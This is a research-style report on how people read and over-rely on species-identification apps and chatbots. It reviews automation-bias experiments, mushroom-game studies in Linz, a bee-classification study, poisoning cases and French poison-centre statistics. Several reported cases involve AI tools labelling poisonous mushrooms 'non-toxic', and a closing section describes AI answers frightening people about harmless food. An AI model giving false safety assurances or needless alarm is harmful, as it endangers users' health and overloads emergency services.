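Experience doesn't reliably correct these readings. New Yorkers had seen rain percentages since 1965 and did best, but people in Amsterdam, who had seen them since 1975, did no better than other Europeans. Across all five cities, people who had seen such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2). The Dutch weather service had explained the percentages partly in terms of how many regions would get rain. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn reports that many people in the United States still take a 20% chance of rain to mean 20% of the area or of the time.

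The misreadings, however, had little effect on what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who understood the forecast, 54% for those who thought it referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. *Decisions With Uncertainty: The Glass Half Full* also finds the weather research encouraging. Earlier studies had compared people's decisions with a rational ideal and found many errors, whereas the newer ones compare people who get uncertainty information with people who don't.

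A walker who misunderstands a 92% score may still sensibly treat it as "more likely than 60%". That is enough for deciding whether to take another photograph, but not for deciding whether to eat a mushroom, because the safety of eating it depends on what makes up the other 8%. Weather forecasts also differ from app scores in that everyone finds out the next day whether it rained.

### How good does 92% seem?

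People judge the same accuracy differently depending on how a mistake would affect them. In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) asked 50 people to rate imaginary systems, such as a home alarm that recognized members of the household. Each system was described with 16 combinations of precision and recall, the measures used earlier for bird sound apps. From the ratings, they estimated how much weight people gave to precision, on a scale from 0 (only recall mattered) to 1 (only precision mattered).

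When the alarm texted the owner about a stranger, the weight on avoiding false alarms was 0.42, so people cared somewhat more about catching every intruder. When the same alarm called the police, the weight rose to 0.53 because a false alarm had worse consequences. A user of a mushroom app may need both kinds of reliability at different times. Someone planning dinner needs nearly every mushroom the app identifies as an edible species to be edible, while a parent whose child has bitten into a mushroom needs the app not to miss a poisonous one.

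Kay and colleagues also asked 22 people about weather apps they already used, and compared the answers with the apps' records for Seattle. People rated the same accuracy as more acceptable in their own apps than in an imagined scenario, and differences in accuracy affected their ratings of their own apps less. Both samples were small, and people tend to keep the apps they like, but the result suggests that users who say they would never accept one error in ten may accept it from an app they know.

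Stakes also affect how much people want to know about confidence. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. A plant's name may seem like everyday information when the app gives it, so a user may not think about the risk of someone later eating the plant.

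One of the eight interviewees wanted a figure of 100% for questions about medicines. An app that rounds to one decimal place will display a score of 0.9996 as 100.0%, so rounding alone could reassure a cautious user who follows this rule.

### When the app shows no score

A high confidence score can make people more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with an AI system's advice and rated their confidence in each one from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, a small but statistically significant difference.

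People also become more confident when no score appears. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified the plants and animals in 32 photographs, choosing from six names in random order. They then saw the names again, ranked by a classifier, and could change their answers. About half also saw the classifier's probability for each name.

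Before seeing the ranked names, participants were on average 43% confident in their answers. Afterwards, average confidence was 56% in the group without probabilities and 58% in the group with them. Some of the rise may come from taking a second look at the picture, but most people evidently treated the order as a sign of confidence. They had some reason to, since the first name was right for 59% of the pictures. But they could not tell from the order alone how far the first name was ahead of the second.

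An app that displays only one name gives users even less information, because they can't tell that there was a second candidate. None of these studies tested how people read a single name, but a beginner will probably take it as a definite answer.

A polished page of facts and pictures may also make an identification seem more reliable. One of the chatbot users told Warren and colleagues that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Users can at least follow a link and check the source. The care guide or gallery that an app shows under a plant's name is about the named species, and would look just as thorough if the name were wrong. Some Merlin users understood that this was true of its reference photos. Another Merlin user worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong name would lead learners to believe it.

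Merlin users trusted the app mainly because of its past success, which they can judge only as well as they can notice its failures. A birder who hears a name from Merlin can often check it by finding the bird and looking at it. A cook who eats a hornbeam bolete that an app called a brown birch bolete enjoys the meal and counts the app as right. Harmless mistakes like this make the app seem more reliable without showing how well it would identify a death cap.

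None of these studies included interviews with people who use plant or mushroom apps. The nearest evidence is the forum posts and store reviews described earlier, which come from people who cared enough to write, such as the iNaturalist user who suspected the percentages were random. Users of plant apps probably have more in common with Merlin's beginners than with its experienced birders. The 201 people in the photograph experiment rated their ability to identify animals at 3.4 out of 6 on average, and plants at only 2.0. Before seeing the ranking, they correctly named 48% of the animals and 27% of the plants, when guessing would have given about 17%.

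## When do people follow a wrong identification?

In an experiment with 1,200 participants, people gave the same answer as the program in 45% to 69% of the cases where it was wrong, depending on what they saw beside the name. The experiment recorded what people did with the program's answers, while the Merlin interviews recorded what people say they do with an app's answers.

### Automation bias

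Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before species identification apps existed. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s, defined it as using a machine's prompts as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. On this definition, a walker who would have dug up a mushroom's stem without a phone, but doesn't because the app has supplied a name, shows automation bias even if the name is right. It would be sensible use of the app to dig up the stem, find no sac and then agree that the mushroom is a brittlegill.

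Mosier and Skitka distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999, some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants made both kinds of error, and did worse at monitoring than people who had only the instruments.

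Eating a death cap because an app identified it as a brittlegill is an error of commission. Errors of omission are less obvious with species apps but probably common. For example, a birdwatcher may stop listening for a fifth bird once Merlin has listed four. Picture Mushroom advertises warnings about only some toxic mushrooms, so a user who assumes a mushroom is safe because no warning appears also makes an error of omission. Most experiments with species apps test only errors of commission.

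In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, or failing to monitor a machine closely enough. They explained both by where people direct their attention. For example, someone sorting mushrooms while minding two children has little attention left to check the base of a stem.

### Counting reliance

Suppose a group of beginners has to sort 100 mushroom finds as edible or poisonous with the help of an app. The app is right about 80 of them.

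| | Users accept the answer | Users reject the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| App wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that users accept, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that they reject, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. With only two possible answers, users who reject a wrong one are left with the right one, so they are right 76 + 8 = 84 times. The app alone would have been right 80 times, so users do better than the app even though they accept most of its wrong answers.

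A more sceptical group might accept 68 of the 80 right answers and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. It would also be right 84 times, but its over-reliance would be 20% instead of 60%, and its under-reliance would be higher, at 15%. The two groups would get the same score in an experiment that reported only the share of correct decisions.

Neither rate measures how many people are poisoned, since a user who accepts a wrong "poisonous" throws away an edible mushroom, while one who rejects a correct "poisonous" may eat a deadly one. For foragers, the useful figure is the number of poisonous mushrooms that end up in the basket, whether the user accepted a wrong identification or rejected a correct one.

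When the user has to name the species, rejecting a wrong name doesn't supply the right one, so the first group could be right as few as 76 times. Agreeing with an app also doesn't always mean being swayed by it. A beginner who already thought the mushroom was a brittlegill would have made the same mistake without the app. Researchers can measure the app's influence by asking people for an answer before and after the advice, as in the experiment with 32 photographs described earlier, or by comparing people who got advice with people who didn't.

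### The mushroom game in Linz

The most relevant experiments come from Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, where psychologists and computer scientists built a mushroom app called Forestly purely for research. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes all three studies (XAI stands for explainable AI). The app used a real classifier, which the team trained on several thousand mushroom photographs, some from the Danish atlas, and deliberately kept weak enough to make some mistakes. Herold's *Effects of XAI on Perception, Trust, and Acceptance* (2023), a set of seminar slides summarising the first study, gives the classifier's accuracy as 71%. Participants didn't necessarily see wrong answers 29% of the time, because the team chose the photographs by hand to include right and wrong answers.

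Forestly showed a ranked list of species, each with a percentage and an edibility label. The labels were correct for the species named, so the risk came from misidentification. The app also combined the list into one overall edibility score, which most real apps don't offer. To get the percentages, the team ran the classifier with random parts of the network switched off, which shows how stable an answer is. Every participant saw the percentages, so these experiments can't show whether they help.

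Some participants also saw two kinds of visual explanation. One was the most similar photograph the classifier could find for each species on the list. The other was a heat map, made with Grad-CAM, that marked the parts of the user's photograph that most influenced the identification.

#### Online, with 410 people

In the first study, 410 people imagined gathering mushrooms for a stew. All the species had known look-alikes. For each photograph, participants judged whether the mushroom was edible, decided whether to pick it, and rated their trust in the app. Half first received basic information about how the AI worked. Within each half, one group got the visual explanations and the other got only Forestly's list.

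Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) found in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* that people with the explanations made better decisions, and their trust matched the app's performance more closely. Neither the information about AI nor participants' knowledge of AI or mushrooms, as tested beforehand, made a significant difference.

The improvement from explanations was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one that large. But with about 205 people in each group, even a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ) would be significant. Statistical significance alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations prevented many mistakes.

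The result for mushroom knowledge is surprising, since knowledge ought to help people catch a wrong name. The test format probably explains it partly, because participants had only a photograph, which leaves out much of what a forager would check. The null result for AI education is based on just one short text, and knowing in general how a classifier works doesn't reveal which of its answers are wrong.

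Telling people where a program fails may work better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users judged 15 images of skin lesions using a malignancy score, a reliability score and a heat map. The researchers varied the introduction people received, and only disclosing the program's limitations reliably affected how closely people's case-by-case judgements matched its performance. However, these were ratings of trust and accuracy, and the lay users were not judging their own moles.

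According to Herold's slides, people in the first mushroom study who got no explanations reported higher trust, and people with higher trust sorted the mushrooms less well. Trusting people may have accepted more of the app's mistakes, or people who are bad at judging mushrooms may rely more on an app.

#### At a festival, with 328 visitors

The team repeated the experiment in 2021 at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz. Visitors searched for model mushrooms in an indoor forest of 80 potted ivies and ferns, with wood chips on the floor, recorded birdsong and the smell of fir. When they scanned a code on a model, a tablet showed a photograph and Forestly's answer. After ten mushrooms, the game showed the player how the stew had turned out.

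*Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) analyses data from 328 of 466 visitors, leaving out those who hadn't finished or had played together, such as parents with children. Visitors with visual explanations again did better, both at judging edibility and at deciding what to pick. But the explanations didn't significantly change how much visitors said they trusted the app. A trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement, which is a good reason to measure what people do.

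The study used the ten mushrooms on which answers had varied most in a pilot test. This makes it easier to detect whether a display affects answers, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it would be on ordinary finds, where most people agree.

#### Three kinds of explanation, with 501 people

Festival visitors said they had mostly looked at the similar photographs, and many seemed to have trouble understanding the heat maps. A third study, another online game with 501 participants, therefore tested the explanations separately in four groups. One group saw only Forestly's list, one also saw similar photographs, and one saw heat maps. The last saw several labelled heat maps, each linking part of the picture to a mushroom-related concept.

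In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) found that similar photographs improved decisions most. They warn that heat maps, a standard tool among AI developers, may help ordinary users less than expected.

The researchers had also sorted the explanations by whether they looked reassuring or raised doubts. For example, a heat map raised doubts if it highlighted the background instead of the mushroom. Explanations helped most when a reassuring one accompanied a right answer or one that raised doubts accompanied a wrong answer. The benefit therefore depends on luck. When the app is wrong and the explanation happens to look fine, the user has no reason to object. There is also little evidence on catching mistakes, because only two mushrooms combined a wrong answer with a similar photograph that raised doubts.

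### When similar pictures mislead

A larger experiment in Berlin found that similar pictures can make over-reliance worse. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, recruited 1,200 people from an online work platform to tell apart three species of wild bee that differ only slightly. One has an orange, furry thorax and a shiny brown abdomen, another has a brown, furry thorax with the same abdomen, and the third is orange and furry all over.

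Each person sorted ten photographs alone, then ten with a classifier's help, then ten alone again. Half the photographs in each set were hard, meaning that the classifier had given the correct species less than 80% confidence. Each of the six groups of 200 people saw something different during the assisted round.

| What people saw beside the classifier's name | How often they gave the same answer when it was wrong |
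|---|---|
| Nothing else | 47% |
| Its confidence score | 52% |
| The score and markers for relevant visual features (two methods) | 45% and 48% |
| The score and three similar photographs (two methods) | 63% and 69% |

The classifier's help improved people's accuracy by about the same amount in all six groups, so the harm done by the similar photographs did not show up in accuracy. In the third round, without help, people did no better than in the first, so they had learned nothing lasting about the bees from the ten assisted pictures.

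The 47% overstates the classifier's influence. With three species to choose from, some people would have picked the same wrong one unaided. Participants who hadn't seen the classifier's answer still agreed with it on 57% of all pictures, compared with 72% among those who had. This difference is better evidence of its influence, because the groups all saw pictures from the same pool. But that pool held only 45 pictures, and the classifier got only some of them wrong. The workers also earned six US cents per set of tasks, which gave them little incentive to examine the pictures closely.

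The Linz and Berlin results seem to conflict, most plausibly because the two programs showed users different kinds of evidence. Forestly showed a similar photograph for each candidate species, so a user could compare the closest brittlegill with the closest death cap. The bee program showed three photographs that all supported its own answer. When that answer was wrong, the user saw the three bees of the wrong species that looked most like the one in the picture, which is very persuasive but one-sided evidence. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and the tasks also differed, since Forestly users decided whether to eat a mushroom and users of the bee program named a species.

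If this explanation is right, an app's layout matters a good deal. Pl@ntNet shows similar pictures from its database for each species it suggests (*Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, 2024), so it resembles Forestly. An app that shows one name above a gallery of that species resembles the bee program.

### What a game without poison can show

The Linz team chose mushrooms because psychologists hold that researchers can study trust only where people are vulnerable and uncertain. The festival game's players were uncertain but not vulnerable, since the penalty for picking a poisonous mushroom was a suggestion to order pizza. Players who picked nothing learned that the dinner guests would stay hungry, so the game also treated too much caution as a failure.

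The share of wrong answers that players accepted in the game is a poor guide to how many people would eat a death cap on an app's advice. Real danger should make most people more careful, and a forager can smell the mushroom, cut it open, ask someone or throw it away. But a forager who has spent hours filling a basket has a strong motive to believe the mushrooms are edible, which the players lacked. The samples also included people who would never pick a wild mushroom, and the few people who do eat what an app identifies may be unusually trusting.

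Comparisons between displays are more reliable because both groups played for the same low stakes, so the stakes can't explain why one did better. People who find a comparison of photographs useful in a game would probably find it useful in a wood, although the size of the benefit could be quite different. It also helps that the team asked separately about edibility and picking, because picking is closer to eating, which is what causes the harm.

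Forestly's accuracy stayed the same throughout, and the team says that accuracy may itself affect how much people trust an app. In the 1990s, Parasuraman and others found that people monitoring a machine missed more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. As apps improve, users may likewise become more likely to miss the remaining mistakes, because they rarely see one they can recognize and so have less reason to check.

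### Early errors, late errors and errors nobody notices

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested how much one error damages trust and whether its timing matters. In their study, 364 people played either a military operator looking for security threats or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each person watched a classifier label 14 images. It made either no mistakes or one, which was always to label something harmless as dangerous. The mistake could be serious or minor and come first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

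Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a serious mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a minor mistake on that image. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some participants forgave an early mistake, including one who wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". People in the military role were less forgiving, and the differences were statistically significant only in that role.

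The severity and timing of a mistake have modest effects on trust. Freel and colleagues report that each explains about 4% of the variation in trust, but their test statistics correspond to about 1% for severity and nearly 6% for timing. The 16 combinations of role, severity and timing had about 23 people each. When the researchers left out the people who had seen no mistake, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant. They also cite an experiment with robots in which early severe errors did more harm than late ones, so the effect of timing isn't settled.

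This finding may not transfer directly to species apps. Calling something harmless dangerous is like calling an edible mushroom poisonous, which is the safer mistake. More importantly, Freel's participants could see that the classifier was wrong, but a beginner looking at a small brown mushroom usually can't. If trust falls only after mistakes that people notice, an app that misnames garden daisies will lose its users' trust faster than one that misnames webcaps.

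Lower trust might not change behaviour much. Freel and colleagues mention an older experiment by Parasuraman in which people continued to rely on an automatic engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Practice also doesn't quickly teach people how much to trust a program. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, participants' trust didn't move steadily closer to the program's performance over 15 skin lesions. They also had trouble separating their trust in an answer from their estimate of its accuracy, which is another reason to be wary of trust ratings.

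### Expertise and haste

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. The Linz result on mushroom knowledge fits this, although a photograph may have given experts little information to use. The experienced Merlin users described checking the app's answers, but the interviews couldn't show how often they did.

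Haste probably increases reliance on the app, but neither the Linz team nor Chiaburu and colleagues varied the time available. The best evidence comes from research on other kinds of machines, in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A birdwatcher with a flock passing overhead is in that position, as is a cook with guests due in half an hour. The Merlin users who preferred the app when time was short were often being sensible, since a quick answer is better than none, but their preference also means that people rely on the app most when they are least able to check it.

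### Wrong names in shared records

On citizen-science platforms, a wrong identification that one user accepts can reach many others. According to Audubon, doubtful eBird reports based on Merlin have included a little ringed plover, a species native to Europe, in Arkansas and a South American plush-crested jay in a Michigan backyard. eBird automatically emails alerts about rare birds, so other birdwatchers receive errors like these.

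These cases show that some people follow the app even when its answer is wildly improbable. They can't show how common this is, because someone who dismisses Merlin's suggestion of a plush-crested jay leaves no record. EBird's staff didn't yet know, when Audubon interviewed them, whether Merlin had made the database worse or better. Errors involving native look-alikes are harder to count, because a false record of a Philadelphia vireo looks plausible.

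*Applying deep learning to right whale photo identification* raises the same concern about professionals. Its researchers built a program that matches photographs of individual whales, and they warn of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first solution presented, which they think a high confidence score could strengthen. They did not measure this effect. Although they wanted scientists to use their program, they urge catalogue managers to continue verifying matches independently.

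On Pl@ntNet, users can confirm the suggested species or propose another. The platform estimates each user's expertise from their voting record, weights their votes accordingly, and trains its classifier on the result. This weighting should limit the damage from careless confirmations but may not remove it, because when two beginners both accept the classifier's suggestion, their votes look independent even though both came from the same suggestion. If enough people accept a wrong name, it could become part of the next version's training data.

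eBird asks its users to break this chain themselves, with much the same checks that some Merlin users described, such as comparing the recording with the app's examples and looking for the bird. This is good advice, but a beginner who can't tell two vireos apart by ear will get little from hearing the recording again.

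## What do poisoning cases show?

Several people have fallen seriously ill after eating wild mushrooms that an app or chatbot had identified as edible. These cases show that some users act on a wrong identification when their own health is at stake, which a game with pretend mushrooms could not show. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens or whether apps cause more poisonings than they prevent.

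| Place and date | Tool | What it indicated | What the person ate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2015 | Identification app | Safe | Wild mushrooms | Family in hospital |
| Ohio, September 2022 | Plant identification app | Giant puffballs | Probably destroying angels | Near death, then recovery |
| France, late 2022 | Phone app | Parasol mushroom | Poisonous lepiota | Illness |
| France, late 2022 | Phone app | Fairy ring champignon | Livid pinkgill, a poisonous species | Illness |
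| Japan, November 2025 | AI tool | Shiitake or oyster mushrooms | Wild mushrooms | Emergency room |
| China, reported June 2026 | Doubao chatbot | A wrong identification, with warnings | Poisonous mushroom | Acute kidney failure |
| Wuhan, China, by late June 2026 | AI tool | "Non-toxic" | Mushrooms with the death cap's poison | Three people in hospital, a boy of nine near death, then recovery |
| Zhuji, China, reported August 2026 | AI tool | "Non-toxic" | Wild mushrooms | Hospital |

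### The man in Ohio

*Ohio man nearly dies after eating poisonous mushroom found on his lawn* (Christensen, 2023) describes the case of William Hickman, who noticed some mushrooms while mowing grass in Windham, Ohio. He uploaded a photograph to a plant identifier, which identified them as giant puffballs, an edible species. His family had foraged for generations. His wife distrusted anything from the yard, so she fried the mushrooms only for him. He ate four, and about eight hours later he began vomiting and couldn't stop.

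His wife photographed the mushrooms growing in the grass and sent the picture to a poison centre. The staff thought they were toxic and told her to get him to hospital. Another phone picture had led to the wrong answer, but the staff also knew that he had eaten the mushrooms and then fallen ill. A delay of many hours before symptoms is typical of amatoxins, the liver poisons in death caps and destroying angels. Doctors obtained silibinin, an experimental antidote made from milk thistle, and he survived, though he needed at least six months to feel like himself again.

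WKYC's *The deadly mushroom in your yard*, from a Cleveland television station, adds that Hickman normally used the app to check whether the plants around his house suited his bees. WKYC calls the mushrooms death caps, while Christensen writes that they appeared to be destroying angels. Neither names the app. The mistake is well known, because a young destroying angel is still wrapped in a white skin and looks like a small puffball. Foragers slice it from top to bottom to check for a tiny mushroom inside, which a picture of a lawn can't show. Hickman has since checked other mushrooms with an app, and he told it "I don't believe you" when it identified some as edible.

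### The family from Wuhan

In the most widely reported case of 2026, a nine-year-old boy and his parents picked mushrooms that looked like termite mushrooms on a trip to the hills. Changjiang Daily's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇* (2026) reports that they checked the mushrooms with an AI tool to be safe, got the result "non-toxic" and cooked them. All three fell ill. The boy felt better after his mother made him vomit with salt water, and he went to bed. By the next afternoon he was in intensive care, and he later developed acute liver failure. He went home after eight days of treatment.

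*一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the *People's Daily* health news service 人民日报健康客户端, adds that the parents claimed years of foraging experience. It also describes the AI's answer differently, as giving no indication of poison. If the tool displayed "non-toxic", it made a false statement about safety. If it only gave a name without a warning, the family may have taken the missing warning as a sign that the mushrooms were safe, an error of omission. Neither account names the tool or reproduces its answer.

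The accounts also disagree about where and when this happened. In November, 张 reported for state television that a family of three in Guizhou province had eaten the mushrooms in July. The broadcaster's video summary mentions a nine-year-old boy, acute liver failure and eight days in intensive care, so this is almost certainly the same family. But the hospital that treated the boy is in Wuhan, about 900 kilometres away, and 人民日报健康客户端 places the family there too. Later versions may mention Guizhou because its provincial broadcaster had republished the Changjiang Daily story, which doesn't name a city.

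July is probably the wrong month as well, since the story appeared on 5 July, after the boy had spent eight days in hospital. One headline describes a four-year-old girl in intensive care, but the article below it is about a nine-year-old boy. Anyone counting cases from news reports could easily count this family twice.

### The thinner reports

The remaining cases are much less well documented. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) is a machine-written entry in a public list of AI incidents. It describes a user of Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, who ate a poisonous mushroom despite the chatbot's explicit warnings. The Zhuji case comes from 百态瞭望台's *被AI识别无毒仍住院？* (2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina that has only about a sentence on a man who ate mushrooms that AI had judged non-toxic.

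Financial News' *What Is This Mushroom?* (2025), a South Korean newspaper's summary of a Japanese broadcast, describes a man in his seventies who grilled mushrooms he had picked in the mountains. SEJ's *Using AI To Spot Edible Mushrooms Could Kill You* cites earlier news reports for the case of the Oregon family. Some mushroom apps in 2015 were illustrated guides in which users matched the features themselves, so the Oregon case may not have involved a classifier.

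In nearly all these cases, the evidence about the tool is what the patient or family remembered afterwards. People probably remember an answer as firmer than it was. The Doubao exchange included warnings, but a family could have described it as "the AI said it was an edible one" and left them out.

It is also hard to know what people would have done without the tool. The parents from Wuhan already believed they could identify mushrooms, and they might have eaten them anyway. But they took a picture first, so a correct answer might have stopped them. Without the app, Hickman might have asked a neighbour or trusted his family's experience.

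A wrong name can do further harm after the meal if it delays treatment. Amatoxin poisoning often starts like an ordinary stomach upset, then eases for a day or two while the poison damages the liver. Dimitrova and colleagues worry that false reassurance from apps delays visits to the doctor. Hickman first assumed he had caught a virus. The Wuhan boy's liver tests were only mildly abnormal when he arrived at hospital, but one of them rose overnight from 1.5 to 10 times the normal level and later passed 100 times. A family that still believes the app has little reason to go back to the hospital during the lull.

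### What the French poison centres counted

The best figures on app use come from France, where ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and occupational health, reviews calls to poison centres every mushroom season. From July to December 2022, the centres recorded 1,923 people with symptoms, 30 of whom had used a phone app to identify what they ate (ANSES, *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine*, 2023).

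That is 1.6%, but the centres knew how people had identified their mushrooms for only 660 of the 1,064 meals of foraged mushrooms that made somebody ill.

| Who or what identified the mushrooms | Meals |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 494 |
| Another person | 79 |
| A pharmacist | 31 |
| A book | 26 |
| A phone app | 19 |
| A mycologist from a local association | 14 |
| The internet | 10 |

Some people used more than one method, so the rows add up to slightly more than 660. In three-quarters of the meals, nobody had tried to identify the mushrooms. Pharmacists had checked the mushrooms in more of the meals than apps had, even though ANSES recommends asking a pharmacist and advises against the apps.

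French foragers have long taken their mushrooms to pharmacists, so some who do will fall ill whatever the quality of the advice. The cases therefore don't show that pharmacists are more dangerous than apps. A correct identification doesn't guarantee a safe meal either, because edible mushrooms can make people ill if they are spoiled or undercooked. Experts later identified the mushrooms from 377 of the meals, mostly from photographs, and found that 202 of them contained only edible species.

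The same problem affects the 19 app meals, which account for all 30 people. The centres had both the app's identification and an expert's for only three of these meals. The app was wrong twice, in the two French cases in the table of poisonings, and right once, about a clouded funnel, which is edible only when well cooked. For five more meals, only the expert's identification is known, and three of those involved poisonous species, one of them the death cap. For two, only the app's identification is known, and for the other nine, neither is. So the French data show that an app was wrong in two meals and make a mistake likely in three others.

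Even a complete record of the 19 meals wouldn't show whether apps raise the risk. That requires knowing how many people used an app and came to no harm:

relative risk = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the share of poisoning meals in which somebody used an app, and q is the share among foraged meals that made nobody ill. In the French figures, p is 19 out of 660, or 2.9%. If q were 1%, the risk of illness from a meal checked with an app would be about three times the risk from other meals. If q were also 2.9%, the risk would be the same with or without an app. If q were 10%, the risk with an app would be about a quarter of the risk without one.

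Poison centres can't measure q, because people who eat wild mushrooms without getting ill don't call. The centres also don't hear from people who threw away a death cap after an app identified it. Even with a good estimate of q, the comparison would mix the effect of the app with differences between the people who use one and those who don't. App users may be beginners, who are at higher risk anyway.

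The number of app users among the French cases rose from six in 2021 to 30 in 2022. The increase in total poisonings would account for a rise to only about nine. Better questions probably explain part of the rest. ANSES introduced a special questionnaire in mid-October 2022, and its staff went back through that season's earlier records to fill it in. The amount of missing information then fell by almost half. More people were probably using apps as well, but the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

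Even less is known about cases in other countries. Li, Zhang and colleagues report in *Mushroom Poisoning Outbreaks* that China's disease-control agency investigated 599 mushroom poisoning incidents in 2024. Christensen reports more than 7,250 calls about possible mushroom poisoning in the United States in the first ten months of 2023, compared with about 6,500 in all of 2022. An Ohio poison-centre director told Christensen that staff can't always tell whether a call is related to foraging. Germany began compiling its poison centres' cases in a national register only in January 2026, according to Food Safety News' *Hundreds poisoned by mushrooms in France* (2025).

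Japanese figures show that people make the same mistakes without AI. *毒キノコに要注意！*, a leaflet from the city of Sakai, attributes 105 incidents with 298 patients between 2016 and 2025 to the moonlight mushroom, which people commonly mistake for shiitake or oyster mushrooms. The AI tool gave the man in his seventies those same two names.

### Rain explains most of the ups and downs

ANSES believes that the weather affects the number of poisonings more than the agency's warnings do. A wet autumn brings more mushrooms, more foragers and more mistakes. The French totals support this, because they vary widely from year to year without following the spread of apps. The table combines ANSES's figures with figures from Food Safety News for 2023 and 2024. It has no October or severe-case figure for 2023.

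| Year | Poisonings, July to December | Of which in October | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 607 | 271 | 11 |
| 2017 | 1,386 | 529 | 41 |
| 2018 | 1,125 | 293 | 24 |
| 2019 | 2,025 | 1,157 | 27 |
| 2020 | 1,365 | 764 | 34 |
| 2021 | 1,340 | 603 | 41 |
| 2022 | 1,923 | 1,018 | 37 |
| 2023 | 1,482 | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,363 | 715 | 41 |

The worst year for mushroom poisonings in France was 2019, well before chatbots could process photos. *French mushroom poisonings prompt warning* (Whitworth, 2023) gives a slightly lower total of 1,269 for 2021 and reports that a rainy August in 2023 doubled early cases compared with the year before. Food Safety News lists apps among the methods people tried in 2024 but doesn't give the number of users, so the French series on app use effectively has two data points.

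In autumn 2026, French newspapers and broadcasters blamed AI for a new wave of mushroom poisonings. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reports 211 cases in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region in October, up from 74 in October 2025, under a headline blaming AI. The figures come from the Bordeaux poison centre, whose head, Magali Labadie, wants people to stop using the apps to check what they pick. Labadie may well have heard from many callers who had used one, but Leduc doesn't say how many. The tripling alone is poor evidence that apps were the cause, since October cases across France almost quadrupled between 2018 and 2019.

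The 74 may be more unusual than the 211. Nouvelle-Aquitaine had 16.9% of the poisoning meals in 2022. If it had the same share of the people who fell ill that October, it would have had about 170 cases, not far below 211. The national total for September 2026 isn't unusual either. Leduc puts it at nearly 500 cases, close to the 493 in September 2017. By 21 October, the total since the start of September had reached 700, according to *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026). The "approximately 500" in ANSES's *Mushroom picking* (2025) is a separate figure, which counts cases from 1 July 2025 to early that autumn.

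The deadliest recent outbreak in the United States seems to have had causes other than identification apps. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 39 people in northern California fell ill with suspected amatoxin poisoning. Three needed liver transplants and four died. California usually has fewer than five such cases a year. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) points to heavy rain, which brought up huge numbers of death caps and related mushrooms, and to foragers who had eaten similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. One man who died had thought he recognized a mushroom he used to eat in Mexico. Another patient found the mushrooms in a bag on top of a garbage can.

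Brandecker and colleagues don't mention apps, but they report large gaps in their data, so some people may have used one. The outbreak still shows how many people can be poisoned by mushrooms that look familiar.

### Calls about yogurt

In the same months, French poison centres had the opposite problem. AFP's *Manger du moisi, c’est grave?* (2026), published in late November, describes centres overwhelmed by people whom an AI answer had frightened about something harmless, such as a yogurt one day past its date or a salad that had had a slug in it. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, dates the surge to 23 July, when Google introduced its AI summaries in France. In at least half the calls, people say they have consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologize for calling and explain that the AI scared them and gave them the centre's number.

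Calls in July and August rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille, where the increase later reached 140%. Marseille gets about 40 calls an hour in the evening, and at night one staff member answers them. This is dangerous because emergency doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. In October the centres asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year. They also wrote to Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic asking for better answers, but none had replied by late November.

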